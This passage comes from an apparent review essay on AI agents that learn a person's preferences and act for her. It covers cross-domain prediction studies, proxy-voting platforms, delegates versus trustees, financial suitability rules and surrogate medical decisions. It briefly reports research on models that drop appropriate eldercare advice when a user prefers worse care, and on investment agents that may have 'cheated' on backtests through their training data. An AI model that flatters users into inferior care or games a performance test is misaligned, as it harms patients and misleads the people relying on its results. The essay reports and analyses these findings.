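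Park and colleagues' agents, which read two-hour interviews, appear to be less accurate on tasks further from what people talked about. Kinzinger and Hartmann list the agents' scores, each relative to how consistently participants repeated their own answers. On the General Social Survey, agents given only interviews scored 0.83, and those given only demographics scored 0.74. The agents scored 0.80 on a personality questionnaire and 0.66 on economic games, in which people make decisions about money. An interview about someone's life and opinions is closer to an attitude survey than to a game, which seems to explain the lower score on games.

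The three tests aren't fully comparable, though, because they use different kinds of answers, and choices in behavioural tasks tend to be less reliable than answers to questionnaires. Dividing by an unreliable retest score can make the result too high or too low. Peng and colleagues also point out that the interviews aren't public, so outsiders can't check how often a participant had already answered a survey question in the interview. Whenever that happened, the agent was using evidence from the target domain.

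Peng and colleagues also point out that Park and colleagues calculated correlation differently, which gave much higher figures. For each person, they compared the agent's answers with the person's own across all the questions. Nearly everyone agrees more strongly with certain statements than with others, so an agent that gave the same typical answers for everybody would do well on this measure. The mega-study compared the agents' answers with the people's answers across all the people, one question at a time, and a set of identical agents would fail that test completely.

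Across these studies, predictions are more accurate when the new questions are closer to the known answers. But the studies also differ in their participants, models and measures, so we can't use them to estimate how quickly accuracy falls as that distance grows. Only HugAgent changes the subject of the evidence while keeping the people and the questions the same.

### What people do instead of what they say

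So far the source data have been things people said. Judith's assistant has learned mainly from what she did, and behaviour might reveal habits or priorities that an interview would miss. *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a benchmark called JARVIS-Bench. Forty-two people recorded their meals, work, shopping, travel, exercise and entertainment in a phone app for 28 to 44 days. They also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences, most of them about one of seven areas of everyday life.

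The questions had four options each, so random guessing would get 25% right. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate of 54 language models, got 35.0% right without any information about the person and 55.0% right with the full log. The log added an average of about 12 percentage points across all the models. An explicit profile of the person added only another 3.5 points.

The researchers studied the different areas of life by changing which events the models received. In the drop-one test, they removed all the events from one area. In the keep-only test, they gave the models only the events from one area. With three sizes of GPT-5, removing leisure events reduced accuracy on questions about leisure by 12.8 points, the largest loss for any area. Providing only leisure events raised it by 20.8 points compared with providing no events. The loss from removing events about daily routine was only 0.7 points,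 perhaps because the other events already showed when people got up and went to bed.

These results measure how much evidence about leisure helps with questions about leisure, so they don't show that leisure is the dominant source of transfer, which is how Zhang and colleagues describe it. Transfer would mean that leisure events helped predict what someone prefers to eat or how they like to work. The appendix on cross-domain transfer breaks the results down by model, but it also gives accuracy only on questions from the same area as the events.

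The drop-one results allow a rough estimate of transfer. When the leisure events are removed from the log, for example, any remaining improvement on leisure questions must come mostly from other areas of life. The table compares the average loss across the seven areas with the overall improvement from the full log.

| | GPT-5, average of three sizes | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
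| Improvement from the full log | 7.4 points | 13.1 points | 14.6 points |
| Average loss without same-area events | 5.7 points | 7.7 points | 4.8 points |
| Improvement that remains | 1.7 points | 5.4 points | 9.8 points |
| Remaining share | 22% | 41% | 67% |

These shares are more encouraging than HugAgent's, especially for the two newer models. They are only approximate, because the first row includes questions that span several areas and the second doesn't, and because the average gives every area equal weight. The shares also compare other-area events with the full log, whereas the share of gain retained compares them with same-area events alone. Everyday habits may also be more closely connected than opinions about public policy; for example, someone who goes to bed at three in the morning probably eats, works and shops late too.

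A bigger problem is that a language model invented about half the events to fill gaps in the participants' own records. It worked from a summary of each person's answers to the 100 questions, which the benchmark asks other models to predict. It also followed a plan for placing clues to those answers in particular events. A clue about someone's shopping preferences could have ended up in a description of lunch, and the estimate above would then count its effect as transfer.

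The researchers argue that the invented events strengthen evidence that was already there. Their own check suggests that the real evidence was weak.

| | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the person | 34.7% | 36.0% |
| Real events only | 38.1% | 38.6% |
| Real and invented events | 49.1% | 49.1% |

For both models, at least three-quarters of the improvement depended on the invented events. The researchers point out that when the models also received a profile of the person and a summary of the survey answers, removing the events lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points. But that summary reveals so much about the answers that accuracy would probably have stayed high with any log.

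The choice of participants may also have made the task easier. Seventy people enrolled, and the researchers excluded eight because they did not confirm that the completed log was a plausible picture of their life. This was a sensible quality check, but it removed some of the people the language model portrayed worst.

Judith's 200 investment choices are real, so they avoid this problem, but they cover only one part of her life, and even four to six weeks of real records covering most of daily life improved predictions by only about 3 points. JARVIS-Bench could still provide a proper test of transfer without recruiting more people. The models answered all 100 questions in every drop-one and keep-only run, so the researchers could compare, for example, how well real leisure events and real food events each predict what people prefer to eat.

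## Which ways of teaching a delegate carry over best

A provider can store what it knows about Judith as past choices, written instructions, a list of rules or an interview transcript. Most comparisons of these forms test the delegate within one domain, on decisions that resemble the ones it learned from. The few tests on less familiar decisions suggest that the form matters less than how closely the evidence relates to the decision.

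### Choices and instructions within one domain

In the lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang, 267 people each taught one delegate through 13 choices and another through written instructions. The match rate was 74% with the choices, 71% with the instructions, and 65% with no personal data, so the instructions produced about two-thirds of the gain that the choices did.

Two choices could match the instructions only if they came from the hard pairs or from pairs designed to reveal departures from standard economic theory. Two easy choices raised the match rate to just 68%.

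The instructions did worse mainly because people found them hard to write. When Claude used the same 13 choices to write a description of each person, a delegate that read the description matched 73%. Descriptions written by GPT-5.4 worked no better than people's own instructions, but GPT-5.4 matched 74% when it read Claude's descriptions.

Instructions worked especially badly for people with less orderly preferences. For example, someone might prefer a guaranteed prize to a gamble but switch to the gamble when the chance of winning either prize halves. Standard theory rules out such reversals. The delegate taught by instructions and the one taught by choices did about equally well for people who showed no reversals, but each reversal lowered the match rate by about 4 points with instructions and 2.6 points with choices.

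The subjects also picked which delegate should act for them. The delegate taught by choices worked better for 46% of them and the one taught by instructions for 28%, with ties for the rest. Of the subjects for whom one delegate was better, only 56% picked it, which isn't significantly different from chance. Judith's view of how best to teach her assistant is therefore weak evidence about what will work.

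These findings come from new decisions that closely resembled the old ones. Ellis and Huang multiplied the prizes by ten in two of the 13 pairs, made slight changes to five others, and altered the probabilities in the six that tested for reversals. The experiment can't show whether teaching by choices or by instructions would carry over better from investing to surgery.

A provider can also compress a long record into a profile. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) turns people's past ratings into written descriptions of their values. The ratings contained the most information about how a person would rate new items, followed by the descriptions and then demographics. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the useful information in the ratings. A person can also read and correct the descriptions.

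The content of the profile matters too. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) organised the survey answers of 100 people into profiles covering each person's background, how they make decisions, and what they value. The profiles predicted new answers about 1.2 points more accurately than the raw survey did. Nearly all the benefit came from the values part, and the decision-making part added no significant overall gain. Most of the improvement was on questions about prices, and the values part included people's earlier answers about prices, so the profiles may have helped mainly by making those closely related answers easier to find.

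### Rules that a delegate learns and revises

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents CLIPR, a system that turns conversation with a user into rules. CLIPR starts with examples of upcoming tasks, without the user's answers. A language model looks for differences between the options that the conversation hasn't covered, such as whether a drink is hot or cold, and asks the user about them. It then writes numbered rules such as "Always serve drinks cold".

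CLIPR then tracks how often the user accepts its decisions, in batches. It considers asking another question when

average accuracy − accuracy of the latest batch > α × standard deviation of batch accuracy

where α controls how large a drop it tolerates. Suppose α is 1.5, as in most of the experiments, and five batches of ten decisions score 90%, 80%, 90%, 80% and 50%. The average is 78% and the standard deviation about 15 points, so the threshold is a drop of about 22 points. The last batch is 28 points below average, which triggers a review. The language model decides whether the rules are likely to be at fault, asks the user a question if so, and drafts a revision. CLIPR adopts the revision only if it does at least as well on the decisions already judged under the current rules.

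This last check protects good rules from bad answers. When a simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers, CLIPR accepted only 8 of 33 proposed revisions across three sets of household tasks. The check raised accuracy by 2 to 11 points.

For the study with people, Hyk and Saisubramanian recruited 30 participants aged 18 to 30 and tested three methods on 14 familiar kitchen tasks and 41 new ones. The new tasks introduced other objects, diets or social situations, and some had nothing to do with kitchens.

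| Method | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPR's rules | 84.0% | 87.3% |
| Transcript of the conversation | 69.5% | 85.3% |
| Learning from repeated corrections | 61.4% | 80.5% |

The rules did much better than the transcript on familiar tasks but only 2 points better on new ones, which was not a statistically significant difference. The new tasks also seem to have been easier. In a companion test with simulated users, language models with no information about preferences got 79% of the new tasks right, compared with 55% of the familiar ones.

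The study used a fixed preference profile, so the underlying preferences, such as healthy options over indulgent ones, stayed the same in the new tasks. It tests whether a delegate can recognise an old preference in a new setting, which is useful under covariate shift. It can't show what happens when the preference itself changes. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume preferences are stable, and they designed the revisions to correct mistakes in the original questioning.

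If Judith gives risk more weight in health than in investing, CLIPR could reject a correct revision. A general rule to avoid risk more strongly would fit her treatment choices but worsen predictions of her fund choices. The same rule would pass if it began "in decisions about health". The monitoring also requires several decisions to go wrong first. That might be tolerable for shareholder votes, which come by the dozen, but Judith will decide about her thyroid only once.

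Another practical advantage of rules is that those written by one language model often worked for another in the simulated tests, although results varied between tasks and pairs of models. Judith could therefore take a list of rules with her if she changed provider, but she would need to check that the new model applied them the same way.

### Interviews and unfamiliar decisions

Interviews look well suited to transfer because they cover much of a person's life. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026) tested this with 46 adults. A language model interviewed each of them for about an hour about topics such as their fears, relationships and how they handle conflicts between values. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas, including how to divide money and whether to follow a rule that leads to a bad outcome.

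GPT-5 correctly predicted 40.0% of the answers with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. The majority answer was right 40.7% of the time. The results rule out the interview improving accuracy by more than about 3 percentage points.

A second language model then looked for the cause of 453 wrong predictions. In 85% of them, it found nothing in the interview that favoured the person's choice over the alternatives. It also read the interviews without seeing any answers and noted which option, if any, the evidence supported. That option matched the person's choice only 35% of the time, while the majority answer matched it in 48% of the same cases. People had described general values and fears that were often relevant to a dilemma but not enough to settle it.

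Answers to the dilemmas may have been hard to predict from any source. Five pairs of questions posed the same trade-off in two ways, and participants took the same position on both only 33% of the time. Su and colleagues didn't ask anyone to answer the same questions again later, so there is no test-retest ceiling to compare with the 40%.

Interviews didn't help Park and colleagues predict choices in economic games either. Agents given only demographics were off by an average of 0.27 on a 0-to-1 scale, and agents given interviews and surveys were off by 0.29. When people made the same choices again, they differed from their first answers by 0.21. A longer interview probably wouldn't have helped much. Even on survey questions about attitudes, where interviews did help, a random fifth of each transcript gave about three-quarters of the full interview's improvement over demographics.

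Su and colleagues found no clear benefit from adapting follow-up questions to each participant, even though adaptive questions can pursue whatever is unclear. Twenty-six of their participants answered both fixed follow-ups and adaptive ones, which the model wrote for them. Accuracy was 40.2% with the adaptive questions and 39.4% with the fixed ones, a difference well within chance.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, a study of homeowners' views on windows and doors. People spoke for nearly twice as long when an AI interviewer asked follow-ups, but the resulting digital twins were no better at predicting how those people would rate advertisements. On the graded measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect, twins built from interviews with follow-ups scored 0.743 and those built from fixed interviews scored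 0.742.

A person's rating of one other advertisement of the same kind, with their comments on it, improved accuracy almost four times as much as a half-hour interview did. For the people with adaptive interviews, demographics alone gave an accuracy of 0.731. Adding the interview raised it to 0.743, and adding the rating and comments raised it to 0.787.

It didn't significantly improve predictions of how people would rank marketing claims. Deng and colleagues suggest that one answer may show how positive a person tends to be, while a ranking depends on trade-offs that are harder to infer. Similarly, a single vote against a pay package could show that Judith is sceptical of management but not how she weighs pay against performance.

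### Thirty students and ten shareholder proposals

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (2026), which a Stanford instructor wrote with Piper Fleming and Madeleine Mayhew, describes the instructor's class, in which thirty undergraduates trained AI agents to vote for them. The students first voted on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing that their answers would become a test. In class, each student talked to a language model about how they vote, and a program put the resulting record into the agent's prompt.

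The agents matched their students' votes 62% of the time on average, and two agents matched all ten votes. The article compares the average only with guessing, so the agents may have done no better than a model given no information about the students. Ten votes are also too few to rank the students' methods reliably.

One of the two students with perfect scores began with a paragraph on labour, gender and inequality. After about twenty questions, she noticed that the model's questions kept returning to the same subjects. She asked for ten quick questions that she would probably find hard and controversial, and the new ones covered gun control and healthcare. The other student answered only a few questions but told the model to challenge his answers, and it periodically summarised what it had learned so that he could correct it.

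A third student gave five long answers. Each set out a principle, the evidence the agent should consult, the exceptions, and the cases where the principle should not apply. For instance, his rule on emissions also covered pollution and deforestation, but not other environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues, which he wanted the agent to treat separately. The article doesn't give his agent's score, but it must have been below ten, since other students' agents got the two perfect scores.

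A fourth student let the model choose the questions, then asked what it had assumed about him and how it would vote on matters he hadn't discussed. The answer showed that the model's questions had been too narrow. It also suggested that he cared more about transparency than restrictions, which he agreed with but had never stated.

These examples are more useful as ideas than as evidence for any method. The article singles out the two approaches after they succeeded in the test, and it has no information on whether other students tried something similar and did worse. The agents also prepared for votes by discussing proposals and political views, so moving to the test was a much smaller change than moving from fund choices to votes.

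### Topping up a delegate in a new domain

Together, these studies suggest a way to extend a delegate to a new domain:

1. State which principles the delegate assumes will carry over, and where each one stops.
2. Find the new decisions where those principles conflict or run out.
3. Ask the principal about those decisions.
4. Defer to the principal on the rest.

No study has tested the whole procedure, and some of its steps have better evidence than others. If Judith's assistant had to prepare 40 shareholder votes, it would start by listing what it has learned from her investments.

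| Principle | Assumed for votes | Assumed for thyroid treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up some return to avoid a large loss | Yes, if a proposal affects the company's financial risk | No |
| Prefers the higher return when risks are equal | Yes, if a proposal affects profits | No |
| Buys no tobacco shares | Yes, for tobacco; unknown for other harmful products | No |

Judith can correct the list, for example by saying that she also objects to gambling companies but not to a supermarket that sells cigarettes. The main evidence for this step comes from two students who found something similar useful, though one of them didn't get a perfect score. The list could still be wrong even if she approved it. In the kitchen study, 29 of the 30 participants agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately, yet the rules led to the wrong choice in more than a tenth of the tasks.

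Next, the assistant applies each principle to each vote. Suppose the principles settle 14 votes, conflict on 6 and don't apply to the other 20. One conflict is over a proposal that a packaging company stop supplying cigarette makers, which would cut its profits by 4%. Judith's refusal to buy tobacco shares favours the proposal, but her preference for higher returns counts against it. Of the 20 votes that no principle covers, 11 are on executive pay, 5 on directors and 4 on climate reporting.

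The assistant can't rely on its own confidence to find these cases, as the family-burden example showed, but it can list what is new in the vote descriptions. It can also predict each vote with and without her record. If the prediction stays the same and no principle applies, the prediction probably comes from the language model's default.

CLIPR's search for unanswered differences between options is a version of this step, but it has been tested only on household tasks. The assistant could also wrongly treat a vote as covered by a principle. In Su and colleagues' study, GPT-5 could often quote a passage from the follow-up questions to support a prediction, but those predictions weren't reliably more accurate. Judith should therefore also vote on a few of the 14 items that the assistant treats as settled.

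For the third step, the assistant picks real votes that resemble as many of the others as possible. It might show her two large pay packages, one after a good year for the company and one after a bad year. Suppose she supports the first and opposes the second because she thinks pay should follow results. The assistant asks when that rule wouldn't apply, and she says she would oppose any large payment to an executive who is leaving. Her two votes and this exception might settle 8 of the 11 votes on pay.

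This step has the best support, from the single advertisement rating, the two hard lottery choices, and Li and colleagues' five questions on the relevant subject. All of these tests used closely related questions, so Judith's answers about pay may not help her delegate much with climate reporting.

Adaptive questions have had mixed results, perhaps because they adapt to different things. In the two interview studies, the follow-up questions were about what the person had just said. CLIPR starts with the upcoming decisions and asks about whatever they leave open, and the student with the hard questions directed her agent to subjects she hadn't covered. No one has compared the two approaches directly, but the second seems better suited to a new domain.

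The assistant should store each answer with the domain it came from, so what Judith says about pay doesn't change how it picks funds. It can then check the new rules against her earlier choices, as CLIPR does.

The remaining votes go to Judith. If she doesn't reply in time, the assistant should abstain unless she has told it otherwise, since any vote it cast would mostly reflect the language model's default. None of these studies let a delegate leave a decision to the person, so they don't show how well it could recognise which decisions to hand back. Su and colleagues advise against letting such agents choose between competing values without checking with the person first.

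The procedure gives a very different result for the thyroid decision. None of the principles from Judith's investments carry over, so the assistant can't use her record to decide for her. It can ask how she would feel about regular scans, a lasting change to her voice, or her daughter taking two weeks off work. But the most relevant question is whether she wants the operation, and by answering it she would make the decision herself.

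## What changes between voting, investing and medical decisions

Judith's assistant could prepare most of her votes by asking a few questions, but it had to leave the thyroid decision to her, mainly because it lacked relevant evidence. Voting, investing and medicine also differ in ways that would matter even if the assistant knew her preferences perfectly, such as whether she can reverse a bad choice and whether the law lets anyone else choose for her.

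| | Shareholder votes | Investing | Medical treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the result | All shareholders, and often employees and the public | Mostly Judith | Judith's body, and the relatives who care for her |
| What she trades off | Profit, fairness, social and environmental aims | Return, risk, fees, access to her money | Length of life, side effects, independence, burden on family |
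| Whether the outcome shows the choice was good | Rarely, since one vote seldom decides anything | Partly, but luck has a large effect on returns | Partly, but she never sees how the other treatment would have gone |
| Whether she can undo it | No, but similar proposals often return the next year | Usually, by selling, though she keeps any loss | Surgery no; monitoring can usually give way to surgery later |
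| What the representative owes her | Her instructions, for her own shares; a fund manager's judgement of clients' interests, for fund shares | Advice that suits her finances, goals and tolerance for risk | Her informed consent while she can decide; after that, the choice she would have made |

The outcome of a decision doesn't prove whether the assistant understood Judith. A risky share that triples in value may still have been wrong for her, and she might choose an operation again even if it left her hoarse.

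### AI in proxy voting

Most shareholders don't attend company meetings, so they appoint a proxy to vote for them. Judith's assistant could prepare the votes for shares she owns directly. For shares she owns through a fund, the fund manager usually votes, so her preferences make no difference unless the manager lets clients choose a voting policy.

Fund managers have long bought voting recommendations from two firms, ISS and Glass Lewis. At the start of 2026, JPMorgan's asset management business replaced both for US companies with Proxy IQ, an internal AI platform. According to *New Year, New Proxy Voting Landscape* (Braswell, Emmerich and colleagues, 2026), the platform manages the votes, analyses data on more than 3,000 annual meetings and makes recommendations to portfolio managers. Banking Dive reported that JPMorgan expected to complete the switch in the first quarter of 2026. Torrenzano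 (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, says JPMorgan relies solely on the platform. But if portfolio managers receive recommendations, Proxy IQ is closer to an adviser than to an independent voter.

In *I Built Myself an AI Delegate*, the political scientist Andrew Hall describes writing the principles of the proxy adviser ISS, such as linking executive pay to performance, into a prompt for Claude Sonnet 4. He then compared the model's recommendations on 35 real shareholder proposals with ISS's positions. With the right prompt, they agreed on over 90% of the proposals. Small changes of wording, such as emphasising "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably shifted the agreement rate.

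Agreement would probably be lower on new proposals, because Hall seems to have adjusted the wording using the same 35 proposals. The model may also have read about some of ISS's positions during training. The agreement figure should also be compared with a baseline, such as a program that opposes every proposal. Support for shareholder proposals in the 2026 season was 27.9%, according to *Shareholder support rebounds even as proxy proposals hit new low* (Randall, 2026), so that program would agree with roughly 72% of the vote. If ISS had opposed 25 of Hall's 35 proposals, the program would have matched ISS on 71% of them.

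The effect of wording is a bigger problem for Judith than for JPMorgan, which can employ people to test its instructions. If her profile says she "wants companies to do well over the long term", one model might treat this as a reason to support climate reporting, and another as a reason to oppose the cost.

Hall also made a personal delegate from a written overview of Hall's views on corporate governance. The delegate recommended voting against a proposal that Microsoft report on human rights risks in its AI systems, for reasons Hall shared. Hall's views included a preference for transparency, which might have favoured the proposal, and a dislike of proposals that put ideology ahead of evidence, which counted against it. The delegate resolved that conflict as Hall would have, but one vote is very little evidence that it would do so again.

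### Delegates and trustees

*Responsible stewardship for better client outcomes* commits J.P. Morgan Asset Management to using its "reasonable judgment of what will best serve the long-term interests of our clients". This makes the firm a trustee. It doesn't try to predict what each client would choose, and it can fulfil its commitment without knowing what a particular client thinks about executive pay. Proxy advisers seem to be moving closer to the role of delegate. Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* describes a shift from a single standard policy towards voting frameworks customised for each client.

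When Fulay and colleagues compared the two roles using fictional US voters, the trustee estimated how much a voter would gain from each result. One version combined short-term and long-term estimates:

value of an option = α × short-term benefit + (1 − α) × long-term benefit

Suppose a model estimates that "yes" has a short-term benefit of 40 and a long-term benefit of 70, while "no" has a short-term benefit of 60 and a long-term benefit of 50. The trustee votes no if α is above 0.5 and yes if α is below 0.5. Even if Judith chose α herself, the four estimates would still come from the model.

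The researchers used some policies that experts largely agree on, such as vaccinating schoolchildren and limiting carbon emissions, and some that are contested, such as raising immigration or the minimum wage. When the trustee gave most weight to the long term, its votes moved towards the expert view on the agreed policies and towards the model's own default on the contested ones. Support for limiting emissions rose from 75% with delegates to nearly 100% with trustees, and support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

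The change was much larger for some voters than for others.

| Voter profiles | Contested policies: votes matching the model's default | Policies with expert agreement: votes matching the experts |
|---|---|---|
| Republican, delegate | 19% | 68% |
| Republican, trustee | 62% | 87% |
| Income under $50,000, delegate | 54% | 79% |
| Income under $50,000, trustee | 76% | 88% |

For Democratic profiles, agreement with the default on contested policies fell slightly, from 92% to 86%.

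A shift towards the models' defaults could explain all of these results. The defaults matched the experts on every policy where experts agreed, so the shift looked like better judgement on vaccines and like bias on immigration. The method has no separate step for distinguishing questions of fact from questions of value.

Many of Judith's votes combine the two kinds of question. Experts agree that carbon emissions warm the climate, but that doesn't settle whether a particular company should pay for another report on them. A trustee could use the scientific consensus as a reason to vote yes and ignore the question that depends on Judith's values.

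Her refusal to buy tobacco shares and her dislike of large losses can carry over to some votes, within the limits she has already set. Her permission for the assistant to use its own judgment doesn't automatically carry over, because she lets it judge which funds serve her financial interests but hasn't asked it to judge which social policies would be good for her. Before it votes, it should ask whether she wants a delegate or a trustee, and she might give different answers for directors' pay and climate reporting.

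### From a questionnaire to a portfolio

Most financial advisers don't have 200 recorded choices to learn from, so they start with a questionnaire. Some questions assess a client's capacity for loss from her income, her other savings and when she will need the money. Others assess her willingness to take risks, such as what she would do if her portfolio fell by 20%. The adviser or a program adds up the points and places her in a band such as "cautious" or "balanced". Each band has a model portfolio, with more shares in the riskier ones. An automated adviser then buys the funds and rebalances them when price changes alter the mix.

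The step from score to portfolio depends on the firm's judgement as well as the client's answers. A standard textbook formula shows why:

proportion in shares = (expected return on shares − safe return) / (A × variance of share returns)

Here A is the client's aversion to risk. Suppose shares are expected to return 5 percentage points more than a safe investment, with a standard deviation of 18%. The formula then puts 77% of the portfolio in shares if A is 2, and 39% if A is 4. Judith might score 24 out of 50 on a questionnaire, but her answers don't determine whether 24 points means an A of 2 or 4, so two firms could give her very different portfolios based on the same answers.

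An AI delegate that takes Judith's questionnaire score from another provider would need to know how that provider used it. Her actual choices partly avoid this problem because they show which risks she accepted at known prices.

### What a financial adviser owes the client

US brokers must have a reasonable basis to believe a recommendation is in the client's best interest, and they can't put their own interests first. They have to consider her finances, tax position, goals, investment experience, time horizon, need for cash and tolerance for risk. Registered investment advisers, which include the main automated services, owe her a fiduciary duty, a general duty of care and loyalty. In the EU, firms that give personal investment advice or manage portfolios must check that their choices suit the client's knowledge, finances and objectives, including her ability to bear losses.

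These duties combine the two roles. The client sets her own goals, as she would with a delegate, but an adviser also has to judge whether an investment suits her, as a trustee would. A delegate with a perfect match rate could therefore still give unsuitable advice. If Judith had always kept half her savings in her former employer's shares, an assistant that copied her would predict her choices correctly but leave half her savings exposed to the failure of one company.

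The meta-analysis by Bagaïni and colleagues found that risk questionnaires are a weak guide to people's choices in behavioural tasks. Clients' portfolios may also depend on their adviser's preferences. In a 2017 study of Canadian households, the economists Stephen Foerster, Juhani Linnainmaa and colleagues found that the identity of a client's adviser explained considerably more of the variation in portfolio risk than the client's own characteristics, including risk tolerance. Advisers' own portfolios strongly predicted the ones they chose for clients. The adviser's influence resembles that of a language model's default on a delegate, and it means that Judith's assistant could learn her old adviser's preferences from a record of professionally managed investments.

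Answers also go out of date. Luigi Guiso, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared surveys of an Italian bank's clients from before and after the 2008 financial crisis. The clients had become substantially more averse to risk, and changes in their wealth didn't explain it. A questionnaire that Judith completed during a long rise in share prices may be a poor guide to how she will feel about risk after a crash.

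Investment returns can't replace tests of a client's preferences. *JPMorgan's AI beat the 60-40 in tests; advisors aren't worried* (Shaw, 2026) describes an experiment in which JPMorgan's AI agents always beat a standard portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds on historical data. The researchers couldn't rule out that the agents had in effect cheated, and a model's training data can include which assets later did well. Even a genuine success would show that the agents invested profitably, but not that they followed a client's preferences, because a client who can't tolerate large falls in value may be right to accept a lower return.

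When Judith sells her house and invests the proceeds, the assistant can still assume that she won't buy tobacco shares and dislikes large losses. It has to ask again when she will need the money, whether she plans to buy another home and how large a loss she could afford. If she says she wants rapid growth but her past choices were cautious, it should point out the conflict before it invests anything, since either her stated goal or her record could be out of date.

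### Substituted judgement

Judith can make her own decision about her thyroid, so her doctors need her informed consent, and the assistant can only help her prepare. If a stroke left her unconscious, a surrogate, usually a close relative, would have to decide for her.

In many countries, surrogates aren't free to choose whatever they think best. Under the principle of substituted judgement, as *Paediatric Preference Prediction* explains, the surrogate works out what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if she were able to, and then makes that decision. The alternative is the best-interests standard, which *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* defines as choosing whatever best promotes the patient's overall well-being. A surrogate who uses substituted judgement acts as a delegate, while one who uses best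 interests is closer to a trustee.

The law doesn't treat a relative's preference as a substitute for the patient's, but a language model might. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested how AI advice changed when a user wanted an inferior form of care, using 112 eldercare cases in which the user was either the patient or the patient's child. It measured how much more often models abandoned appropriate advice when the user expressed that preference than when the user sent a neutral message. The increase was 1.3 percentage points smaller for children than for patients (95% interval −7.1 to 4.7), so the models showed no clear tendency to give the patient's wishes more weight. If Judith's daughter used the assistant during an emergency, it might shift towards what the daughter wanted and present the result as Judith's choice.

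### How well relatives predict a patient's wishes

Researchers usually test surrogates by asking patients what they would choose in a hypothetical medical situation and asking relatives to predict the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 scenarios. Surrogates predicted correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patient had chosen were no more accurate than next of kin assigned by law, and discussing treatment preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

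Later reviews give similar figures but include some evidence that discussion helps. In *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, which covers scenarios involving cognitive impairment, median agreement was 71%, with the middle half of results between 64% and 75%. In one of its studies, earlier discussion was associated with better predictions, and in another, surrogates predicted better after hearing the patient talk about values. But *I Wish I Knew* (2025) describes other research in which advance care planning didn't significantly improve people's predictions of their partners' preferences.

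High agreement can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, relatives predicted patients' choices in four stroke scenarios with 76.5% accuracy overall. In one scenario, 96% correctly predicted whether the patient would accept a drug that dissolves blood clots. However, 97.5% of patients accepted it, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been slightly more accurate. The study used kappa, which measures agreement beyond what the overall frequency of each answer would produce by chance:

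kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement was 95.1%, so agreement corrected for chance was (96 − 95.1) / (100 − 95.1), or about 0.18. In another scenario, about an operation to remove the clot, relatives correctly predicted the patient's choice 87% of the time, but 90.5% of patients refused the operation, so predicting refusal for every patient would have been more accurate.

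Shalowitz and colleagues obtained a similar result with a simple rule based on public opinion. It predicted that patients would want life-saving treatment if they had at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates in 78.4% of the same cases. Both figures are higher than 68%, probably because the researchers could apply the rule only to easier scenarios.

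These studies test transfer on a large scale, with people as the predictors. A husband or daughter usually has decades of evidence about how the patient spends money, argues, worries and treats other people, a much broader source than Judith's 200 fund choices. Yet in these scenarios, they did no better than a rule that made the same prediction for everyone.

The evidence might still be useful to a better predictor, because relatives may misread it or find it hard to put their own preferences aside. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* suggests that errors can come from differences in attitudes to risk, even when people are trying to follow their partner's wishes. Others may have a different aim. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* describes a study in which 78% of surrogates focused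 more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

### Treatment wishes that change

A correct prediction can become wrong as a patient's health changes. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks after an acute illness. Only 61% gave stable ratings for the importance of extending their life. At least 80% gave stable ratings for each of the other five aims, which included independence and comfort, with comfort the highest at 86%.

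A delegate that stored "wants to stay comfortable" would therefore stay right for longer than one that stored "wants to live as long as possible". But it would learn less about the particular patient, since 89% of patients rated comfort as important at the start, compared with 43% for extending life.

*Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients* found that roughly half the participants across its studies wanted life-sustaining treatment. One study that followed patients over time reported that their preferences changed considerably with their symptoms, emotions and family influence. In *End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, most older patients with several illnesses accepted treatments such as resuscitation in their current health, but fewer did when asked to imagine being terminally ill or dependent on others.

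Even a record of Judith's medical choices made while she was healthy would have to transfer to when she is ill. If she writes today that she would refuse a ventilator, she is predicting how she would feel in a situation she has never experienced. Her statement may still deserve more weight than anyone else's guess, but a delegate should record her health when she makes it and ask her again if her health changes seriously.

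### Predicting from other patients

The population rule was an early form of a patient preference predictor, a program that uses other people's answers to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* credits the formal proposal to Annette Rid and David Wendler in 2014. They wanted to survey large numbers of people about their demographics, health, values and choices in hypothetical medical situations. The program could then find people like the patient and report, for example, that 90% of them would refuse the treatment.

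*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographics, one used information likely to be in medical records, and one added richer information about personal preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6% accuracy. Because the demographics-only model also beat the partners, much of this success didn't require detailed knowledge of the person.

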